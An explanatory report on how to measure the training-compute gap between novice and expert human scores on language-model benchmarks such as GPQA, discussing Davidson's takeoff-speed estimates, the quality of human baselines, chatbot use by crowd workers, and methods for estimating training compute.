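# Novice and Expert Human Scores on Language Model Compute-Scaling Curves

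## What the compute gap between novice and expert means

The compute gap between novice and expert is how much more computation it takes to train a language model that matches a specialist on a test than one that matches a person without the specialist's knowledge. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer questions. To measure the gap, researchers give the same questions to people and to models, plot the models' scores against the computation used to train them, and find where the curve passes the novice and expert scores.

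GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's field answered 65% correctly, while non-experts (scientists from other fields with unrestricted web access) answered 34% correctly. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher. The compute gap between novice and expert on GPQA is how much more training computation a model that scores 65% uses than one that scores 34%.

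A benchmark is a test with fixed questions and fixed scoring, and accuracy is the share of questions that a person or model answers correctly. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four answers per question, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. The non-experts' 34% is only nine points above this guessing level. A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people. "Novice" and "expert" refer to the lower and upper baselines in a given study, so their meaning varies between tests. GPQA's novices have advanced scientific training, whereas the novices on another test may be crowd workers paid a few dollars to answer questions online.

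### From two scores to a ratio of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the totals are so large, researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and two OOMs are a factor of 100.

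Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, plotted accuracy against estimated training compute for GPQA Diamond, a more stringent selection of GPQA's questions. Below 10^24 FLOP most models barely beat guessing, and some fall short of it because they mishandle the question format. Past that point accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. A line through such points is a compute curve, and the 12 points per OOM are its slope. How to fit the line properly is a matter for later; here a straight one will do:

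score = a + b × log10(C)

C is training compute in FLOP, b is the slope, and a is the intercept, which fixes how high the line sits. The training compute at which the line reaches a human baseline is the crossing point for that baseline. Write N for the novice score and E for the expert score. Solving the equation for each gives log10(C_N) = (N − a) / b and log10(C_E) = (E − a) / b. Subtracting one from the other removes a and leaves the compute width, the distance in OOMs between the two crossing points:

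width = (E − N) / b

For GPQA, the compute gap is (65 − 34) / 12, or about 2.6 OOMs, so matching the experts takes roughly 380 times as much training compute as matching the non-experts.

Locating the crossing points requires a value for a. Suppose, for illustration, that the line starts from the guessing level of 25% at 10^24 FLOP. It then reaches 34% at about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 65% at about 2.2 × 10^27. If the line started ten times further to the right, both crossing points would move by one OOM and the width would stay at 2.6 OOMs. An error in the line's height therefore doesn't change the width, but an error in its slope does. With 15 points per OOM instead of 12, the compute ratio between the crossing points falls from 380 to about 120, and with 10 points it rises to about 1,260.

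The GPQA figure is a first approximation for two further reasons. The human scores come from the wider set of GPQA questions, while the slope comes from the Diamond subset, on which people would score differently. The line also cannot be straight everywhere, because it has to flatten near the guessing level and near 100%. The novice score is close to where the line flattens at the lower end, so the novice crossing point is less certain than the expert one.

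Models crossed this gap in about two years. In Epoch AI's record of GPQA Diamond scores, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49% in August 2024 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025. Larger training runs explain only part of this gain, since developers were also getting more out of each FLOP.

### Physical and effective compute

Effective compute combines two kinds of progress, more training compute and better algorithms, in one unit. It is the amount of training compute that an older method would have needed to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 1/61 as much compute to match the translation quality of Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier. One FLOP spent on a Transformer was therefore equivalent to 61 FLOP spent on Seq2Seq,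 at that task and level of quality. The same paper found an eightfold saving in about one year between two Go programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the method to text by tracking how little compute later models need to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. It notes as a weakness that the result depends on the performance level chosen as the reference. The method also requires later models that at least match that level and whose training compute is known.

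The distinction between physical and effective compute affects the width because Epoch AI's horizontal axis is physical compute, while the models on it come from different years. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms became three times as efficient with each tenfold increase in FLOP along the curve. Each physical OOM would then equal about 1.5 effective OOMs, and GPQA's width of 2.6 physical OOMs would become about 3.8 effective OOMs. A developer can use the physical width to see how much larger the training run was in practice, and a forecaster can use the effective width to see how much total progress, from compute and algorithms together, separated the two levels.

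### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Forecasters had a use for such a number. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being very useful to being able to do practically all mental work. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures this from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them, weighting each task by what people earned for it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably do the engineering and reorganisation needed to use the AI for the task, and could do so within a year.

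The calculation divides the effective FLOP gap by the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run. The gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and the growth comes from better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, a gap of 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year gives eight years. Davidson's simulation also lets AI speed up AI research, which shortens the time to about five years. In the simple version, each OOM of error in the gap shifts the forecast by two years. Davidson ranked the gap second among the inputs that were both very important and very uncertain, after the total compute needed for the 100% system.

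The 20% system did not exist, so nobody could measure the gap directly. Davidson instead collected eight considerations and weighted each from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Davidson's tentative reading of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train the 100% system | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of the best AI in 2022 | Limits where the gap can start | 3 |
| Length of the tasks on which AI must train | Over 5 OOMs | 2 |
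| Differences in compute needs between domains | Over 3 OOMs, best guess about 5, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Growth of ability with compute within one domain | Over 4 OOMs, best guess about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | Best guess about 3 OOMs, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

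Overall, he guessed about 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and wrote that neither 1 nor 8 would surprise him. The slides for his talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a median of 3 to 4.

### The evidence from single domains

The fifth row of the table concerns the novice–expert width. Davidson used two cases of very different quality to estimate how much extra training compute it takes to cross the human range within one domain.

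Davidson's case for language rests on GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 100 times the training FLOP, and Davidson allowed a further factor of three for better algorithms, which makes about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. His "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do them all, or 5 OOMs. He then subtracted one OOM because developers had since found a more efficient way to divide compute between model size and training text. The calculation uses no human test scores. It rests on one informed person's impression of two models, and Davidson called the comparison between such impressions and the range of human ability "fraught". He also looked briefly at published scaling studies, in which 2 OOMs of compute raised scores on large collections of benchmarks by about 10 to 40%. If those are percentage points, the slope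 is 5 to 20 points per OOM, a range that includes Epoch AI's later figure of 12 for GPQA Diamond.

Davidson trusted his estimate for Go more than his estimate for language because Go has measured human ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The width formula, with Elo points in place of percentages, therefore gives a gap of between four and nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. But Davidson noticed that this starting point was too low for an economic question, since an intermediate amateur earns nothing from Go. Starting a little below professional level halves the range to about 1,400 points and the width to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

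The two cases came out at about 4 OOMs for language and about 1 for Go, but the entry in the table is higher than either, at "over 4, best guess about 5". Davidson raised it because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in every domain that people pay for. The correction is reasonable, but the part above 4 comes from a judgement about differences between domains rather than a measurement, and that judgement already has its own row and weight.

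### Whether one domain can stand for the economy

A reviewer of the draft thought most of this evidence should be cut. The comments, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, are headed "severity: high". The reviewer argued that the gap is the difference in training compute between the paid task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. AI had already passed through the whole human range in some domains without entering it in others, so the reviewer considered the distance from amateur to champion within any one domain "fundamentally the wrong sort of thing" to look at.

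The width within a domain may be too large or far too small. It may be too large if, for example, it includes levels of play at which nobody makes a living, and where motivation and practice separate people as much as ability does. It may be far too small if domains start at different levels of compute. Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, translation and legal drafting, and AI needs 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute to get from novice to expert in each. If translation begins at 10^22 FLOP and legal drafting at 10^28, the distance from the first novice mark to the last expert mark is 8 OOMs, although the width in each domain is 2.

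The reviewer proposed replacing widths with a map of intellectual work. Each region's area would represent the size of its market, and its altitude would represent its difficulty for AI relative to humans who compete for the work, in OOMs. The gap is then the highest point minus the lowest. The image comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured AI capability as a rising tide that floods one region after another. On this view, comparisons between domains deserve much more weight, and estimates from narrower evidence are lower bounds. The reviewer added that averaging lower bounds makes no sense. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 4, then the gap is at least 4, and the average of 3 is too low.

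In his report, Davidson uses Moravec's picture to explain what the gap means, labels the single-domain evidence a "low-end estimate", and gives it a weight of 3, against 4 for the comparison between domains. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also concedes that the evidence from brain sizes, which points to a small gap, treats intelligence as a single dimension and ignores that AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others.

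These concessions leave the point about averaging unanswered. Davidson's overall guess of about 4 OOMs, which he based partly on a weighted average, is no higher than the "soft lower bound" he drew from single domains and is below the 5 OOMs he drew from task length. There are some sound reasons for a lower estimate. A company that cannot easily hand over a fifth of a job may have no use for AI until it can do nearly the whole job, which would narrow the gap whatever the benchmarks show. The total compute needed for the 100% system also caps the gap. But Davidson describes the low figures from brain size as underestimates, so they should not pull down a larger estimate, and the reviewer has the stronger argument on averaging.

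Given this objection, the forecast needs the crossing points as well as the novice–expert width. A width of 2.6 OOMs on GPQA is evidence about how long AI might spend between two levels of human skill in graduate science questions, but not about when AI would enter the human range in law or plumbing diagnosis. That timing depends on the crossing points in those fields, and so on the intercept a, which cancels when one crossing point is subtracted from the other to get the width.

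## Deciding who counts as a novice and who as an expert

Finding a crossing point requires a human score, so the measurer must first choose whose score to use. Benchmark makers have recruited very different people. The table compares three tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law; GPQA; and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The MMLU scores come from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), and the MATH scores come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects published human baselines.

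| Test | Lower group | Score | Upper group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks | 34.5% | Strong exam candidates (an estimate) | 89.8% |
| GPQA | Scientists with, or working towards, a doctorate in another field | 34% | Scientists with, or working towards, a doctorate in the question's field | 65% |
| MATH | One computer science doctoral student | 40% | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |

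The lower-scoring groups, crowd workers on MMLU and scientists on GPQA, scored within half a point of each other. But the scientists would very probably score far above 34.5% on MMLU, which includes many high-school questions. Models also reached the two scores years apart. GPT-3 had passed the crowd workers by 2020, with 43.9% on MMLU, while Claude 2 reached the mid-thirties on GPQA Diamond only in 2023. A claim that AI reached "novice level" in a certain year means little unless it names the group.

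The right group depends on what the number is for. Davidson, for example, left ordinary amateurs out of his Go estimate because they earn nothing from the game. Testing whether a chatbot could give a member of the public a specialist's knowledge requires scores from members of the public. Doctoral scientists from a neighbouring field are too strong a group.

On GPQA Diamond, where model scores rise 12 points per OOM of training compute, each extra point on a human baseline raises the compute needed to match it by a twelfth of an OOM, or about 21%. A higher novice score narrows the compute width between novice and expert, and a higher expert score widens it.

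### Recruitment and sample size

Stricter credentials usually raise the human score, so models need more training compute to match it. But two groups with the same credential on paper can score very differently. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert scores for GPQA Diamond: 81.2% for people with or working towards a doctorate in the question's field, and 69.7% for PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI. The 11.5-point difference corresponds to about nine times as much training compute. Part of it must come from something other than the credential, perhaps effort or testing conditions. The Lab would like to separate doctoral students from researchers with years of experience, but finds too few published scores with consistent labels.

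Screening has a similar effect at the lower end. For ScienceQA, a test of school science, crowd workers needed at least a high-school education and had to pass practice questions first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their MMLU workers only as "unspecialized". The Lab puts both groups in its lowest tier, "average human". A qualification test removes careless workers, which raises the novice score and narrows the width, but it also makes the novices less like the general public.

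Small samples add noise to the crossing point but don't bias it in either direction. The two MATH scores come from two individuals, and another doctoral student might have scored 25% or 60%. The number of questions also limits precision. If a group answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) is about the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score of 65% on 100 questions, that is 4.8 points, which at GPQA's slope moves the crossing point by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. Recruiting more people to answer the same 100 questions does not remove this error, because part of it comes from which questions are on the test.

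### Pay, time and tools

Two recent human baselines tested people under very different conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists worked in eight teams of four or five, with four and a half hours for 23 problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 machine-learning researchers for eight open-ended tasks, in which the researcher plans experiments and interprets the results while an AI coding agent writes and runs the code.

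Epoch AI gave prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams and $150 to the other participants. Jaffe and Sherburn put their specialists' average salary at $119 an hour, and also paid them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. Higher pay should make people try harder, which would raise their scores and push the crossing point up, but neither study varied the pay, so the size of this effect is unknown. Specialists usually earn much more for taking a test than crowd workers do. Some of the gap between a crowd-worker novice and a well-paid expert may therefore come from effort, which would make the compute width larger than the difference in knowledge alone would.

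A short time limit lowers human scores and so lowers the crossing point. The FrontierMath teams had about 12 minutes per problem if they worked on one at a time, or somewhat under an hour of one person's time per problem if members worked separately. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time, and notes that a model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The time limit mattered less in TasteVal, where researchers had up to 120 hours and none used them all.

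Access to tools, by contrast, should narrow the width, because looking things up probably helps novices more than experts, who already know more of the answers. The FrontierMath teams could search the web and write code but could not use generative AI, and TasteVal's specialists could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Web access does not turn a novice into an expert, since GPQA's non-experts had unrestricted web access and still scored only 34%. If the models on the curve had to answer without the web, the crossing point compares people who could look things up with a model that could not.

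Practice with the format matters too. In TasteVal, an automatic monitor sent back experiment descriptions that were too vague to carry out. It rejected 5.6 per run from the human experts and about 0.5 per run from Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, so they were evidently learning what the monitor would accept. Rejections didn't use any of the computing budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the experts were held back. On a one-hour exam, unfamiliarity with the format could lower people's scores by several points.

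### Averages, best attempts and pooled teams

The same human answers can give very different baselines depending on how the measurer combines them. The eight teams in the FrontierMath competition generally solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it raises the human score to 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, the best AI system on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22%, which is above the team average but below the pooled score.

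The pooled score gives people eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving every problem, at least one of the eight would succeed on 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81% of problems. The actual pooled score was 35%, so the teams mostly solved the same problems, and most of the others were too hard for all of them. The 19% average is probably too low for a fully staffed team, because no team had a specialist in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimated human performance on these problems at 20–30%. At GPQA's slope, used here only as an illustration, the 16 points between the average and the pooled score would equal 1.3 OOMs, or a factor of about 20 in training compute.

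Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by difficulty.

| Whose score | On the 23 competition problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 30% |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 37% |

From these figures Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30–50%. However, when Epoch AI ran o4-mini-medium on the full benchmark, it scored 19%, about half of its reweighted 37%. The likely reason is that the easier problems chosen for the competition were easy even for their level, which made Epoch AI doubt its adjustment. If the human scores are inflated in the same proportion, the baseline would be about 15–27%. This correction is crude, but it suggests that 30–50% is too high, as is any crossing point based on that range.

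In TasteVal, at least two specialists tried each task, and the best result is the expert baseline. The best result reflects luck as well as skill. It is always at least as high as the average, so using it raises the expert crossing point. It also tends to rise with the number of people who try. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. Adding three specialists to a task would tend to raise the baseline even if they were no better than the first two.

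Jaffe and Sherburn average a model's results over six runs per task, so a model's typical run has to match the best human run. Opus 5.5 still beat the expert baseline, reaching the same score with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Experimental compute is the compute used for experiments during the task, not the compute that trained the model. Its lead over a typical specialist would be larger. Expert baselines include so few people partly because they are expensive. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

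Committee scores have a similar problem. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab records 77% for average individuals and 98% for a panel that gets credit for a puzzle when at least two participants solved some part of it within two tries. A majority vote can move a score in either direction. If five people answer independently and the majority answer counts, the committee scores 84% when each person is right 70% of the time, but 32% when each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore tends to raise experts' scores and lower novices' scores on hard questions, which widens the compute width without anyone knowing more or less. A committee figure may also not be a test score. The Lab's 79.6% for PRBench Finance, a finance benchmark, is how often human experts agreed.

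The simplest remedy is to use the average score for both people and models, and to report the best or pooled score as an upper reference point. Averages are easier to compare between studies because they do not rise with the number of people tested.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Crowd workers are the cheapest novices to recruit, but since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 some have been passing questions to a chatbot. This could affect any crowd-worker baseline collected since then. The MMLU workers could not have used a chatbot this way because they took their test in 2020 or earlier.

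Rates of AI use are highest on Mechanical Turk. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers there used a language model for a summarising task, which chatbots do well. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% of 50 on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants shared closely related internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 49 separate people.

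Estimates of AI use on Prolific vary with the task and the method. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) compared 928 participants' keystrokes with the text they submitted and concluded that about 9% had used AI or some other outside help. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those.

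These results are compatible because the higher figures are shares of people in particular studies, while the 1% is an average over every kind of study. The 1% also leaves out other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month, though choosing weekly ChatGPT users may raise the estimate. People may be tempted to get help on a knowledge test, and about half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved knowledge or reasoning. For a novice baseline from Prolific, it would be prudent to allow for several per cent.

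If a share f of the answers comes from a chatbot, the measured novice baseline is (1 − f)N + fM, where N is the workers' unaided score and M is the chatbot's score. Suppose N is 34% and M is 87%, which is Grok 4's score on GPQA Diamond. If f is 1%, the baseline rises by half a point, which hardly matters. If f is 9%, it rises by 4.8 points, the novice crossing point moves up by a factor of 2.5, and the compute width shrinks from 2.6 to 2.2 OOMs. If f is 84%, the measured novice score is 78%, which is higher than the score of GPQA's experts. These are upper estimates, because people who use a chatbot often do so for only part of a study.

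The bias can raise or lower scores. Asher and colleagues found that the participants they flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67.4% correct against 90.9% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that they used chatbots for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. Scripted survey bots also lower scores towards the level of guessing. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that found probable bots in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve providers and in about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, objected that outsiders cannot check the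 tool.

Safeguards against AI use work unevenly. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of them for AI use. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Researchers also cannot count on noticing AI-generated answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that only 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen such answers, though some of the others may have missed them.

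Multiple-choice benchmarks are the hardest to protect from AI use, because a worker can read a chatbot's answer and click on it without pasting anything. Sehgal and colleagues found that half of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers. Workers also have little to lose. Of the submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI, all 60 with a payment decision were paid. For a new novice baseline, supervised in-person testing is probably worth the extra cost.

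### Accepting a published baseline

Wei and colleagues argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI, and they offer a checklist for better ones. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had the same problem when it pooled published scores, because sample sizes, incentives, time limits and tool access varied so much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. The developer should also justify any summary statistic that is neither the mean nor the measure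 used for the model.

A measurer who wants to mark a published score on a compute curve can turn these requirements into conditions:

1. The source says who took the test and how they were recruited, and they are the people the question is about.
2. People actually sat the test. An estimate from other exams needs a label saying so.
3. There are enough people and questions to calculate an error bar. One person's score is an anecdote about that person.
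4. People and models answered the same questions, or the source gives results by difficulty so that the measurer can adjust for the difference.
5. The source states the pay, time limit and tools, and the models had comparable access to tools.
6. The human and model scores use the same statistic. If not, the measurer calculates a crossing point for the average and another for the best or pooled score.
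7. For data collected since late 2022, the source explains how it prevented or detected chatbot use. Unsupervised scores from Mechanical Turk should be rejected without this.
8. The novice score is clearly above the guessing level, near which the curve is almost flat.

Few published baselines meet all eight conditions. MATH's two scores fail the third, and MMLU's expert score fails the second. Researchers without a better baseline can still use these scores, but they should calculate one crossing point from a low value of the human score and another from a high value, and report both.

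## Building the compute curve from model scores and training estimates

Once the human scores are settled, the compute width depends on the slope of the curve, which comes from each model's test score and training compute. Anyone with access to a model can measure its score, but developers often keep the training compute secret, so others have to estimate it.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One counts operations. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives six operations for every parameter and every token:

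training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's paper.

The compute estimate for a mixture-of-experts model includes only its active parameters, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute elevenfold.

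The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for memory or for each other. According to *Estimation*, the page documenting Epoch AI's database, it is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Developers seldom publish it, and only 22 of the models in Epoch AI's analysis of what drove the growth in training compute had a utilisation estimate. Guessing 30% when the true value is 50% understates the compute by a factor of 1.7.

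The two methods can be compared when a developer publishes the inputs for both. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI estimated 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from parameters and tokens and 9.8 × 10^24 from chip time, and recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, the two estimates were 1.8 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25. The larger gap, for Llama 3-70B, is about 0.2 OOMs, or roughly 2 points at GPQA Diamond's slope of 12 points per OOM.

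GPT-4's training compute is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI has not published the model's size or the amount of training text. Epoch AI relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a more than fivefold range. That interval may be too narrow. Epoch AI also labels each estimate "confident" (within a factor of 3 either way), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 31). It labels GPT-4 speculative, which would widen the range to about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26.

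Other entries are less certain than their two-digit figures suggest. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI used a reported budget of under €20 million and assumed a price of €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, it multiplied a published number of tokens by a speculative parameter count of 200 billion.

When almost nothing is known about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. These estimates do not belong on a compute curve, because they place the model near the curve by construction and make the relation look tighter than it is. Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from any comparison between benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for filtering them.

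The compute figure also leaves out most of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. If that share were the same for every model, the omission would shift the whole curve sideways without changing the width of the novice-to-expert range. The omission is a bigger problem for distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so counting only Flash's own training run would greatly understate the compute used to produce it.

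### Scores under a common prompt

Epoch AI obtained the scores on the vertical axis by running the models itself, using the same prompt for each. The GPQA Diamond prompt asks the model to think step by step and to finish with a line giving the letter of its answer. Some models could not follow these instructions. For example, 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, far below the guessing level.

In the analysis, scores rose by 12 points per OOM of training compute past 10^24 FLOP on GPQA Diamond, and by about 17 points per OOM on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. The MATH trend is much noisier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-4 scored 21% with nearly three times as much.

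Many of the best models are missing from both trends because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. The analysis's GPQA table lists 48 model versions, only 20 of which have a compute estimate. The highest score among those 20 is 51%, from Llama 3.1-405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58%) and OpenAI's o1-preview (70%) have no estimate. o1-preview had already passed the GPQA experts' score of 65% in September 2024, so models went from the novice score to the expert score in about fourteen months, rather than the two years suggested by the comparison with Grok 4.

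Epoch AI's runs cover a limited number of models, so a measurer may want to add scores that developers report. Epoch AI checked whether the two sources can be combined on GPQA Diamond by comparing eight models' reported scores with its own.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
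| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's scores is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. On average the reported scores are 0.7 points higher, which at 12 points per OOM moves a crossing point by about 14% in compute. The test could easily miss a moderate exaggeration, though, because Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. A developer could overstate a result by 4 points, equivalent to a factor of two in compute, without the difference being significant. The check also covers only one model per developer and one benchmark. It supports using reported GPQA Diamond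 scores when no independent run exists, but not mixing reported scores from other tests into the curve.

### Which models belong on the curve

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% on GPQA Diamond after about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training. GPT-4 had scored 33% after 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times as much. A curve that includes both models mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better algorithms and training data.

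Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. From the scores they extracted a measure of general ability. Within each family whose compute they could work out, this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for over 90% of the variation. Each family had its own line because the families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

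This is a reason to take the slope from a single family, but a family contains few models and often spans little more than one OOM of compute. The table below compares the slopes of three families, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates, with Epoch AI's slopes for the mixed set.

| Models | Compute range (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond, points per OOM | MATH Level 5, points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
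| Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters) | 4.3 × 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^24 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) | 7.2 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^24 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 and 405 billion) | 7.9 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 9 | 9 |
| Mixed set | From 10^24 upwards on GPQA Diamond | 12 | 17 |

The family slopes are all below the mixed slope, but they are very imprecise. If the spread that Epoch AI lists for each GPQA accuracy is its standard error, the family slopes on that test have standard errors of 3 to 6 points per OOM. Fitting one slope to all three families, with a separate intercept for each, gives about 7 points per OOM on GPQA Diamond. This fit leaves out the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 25% and has no compute estimate in the table. If it took as much compute as the Llama 3 model of the same size, adding it raises the common slope to about 12. Two of the families also start close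 to the guessing level, where the curve is flat, which lowers their slopes.

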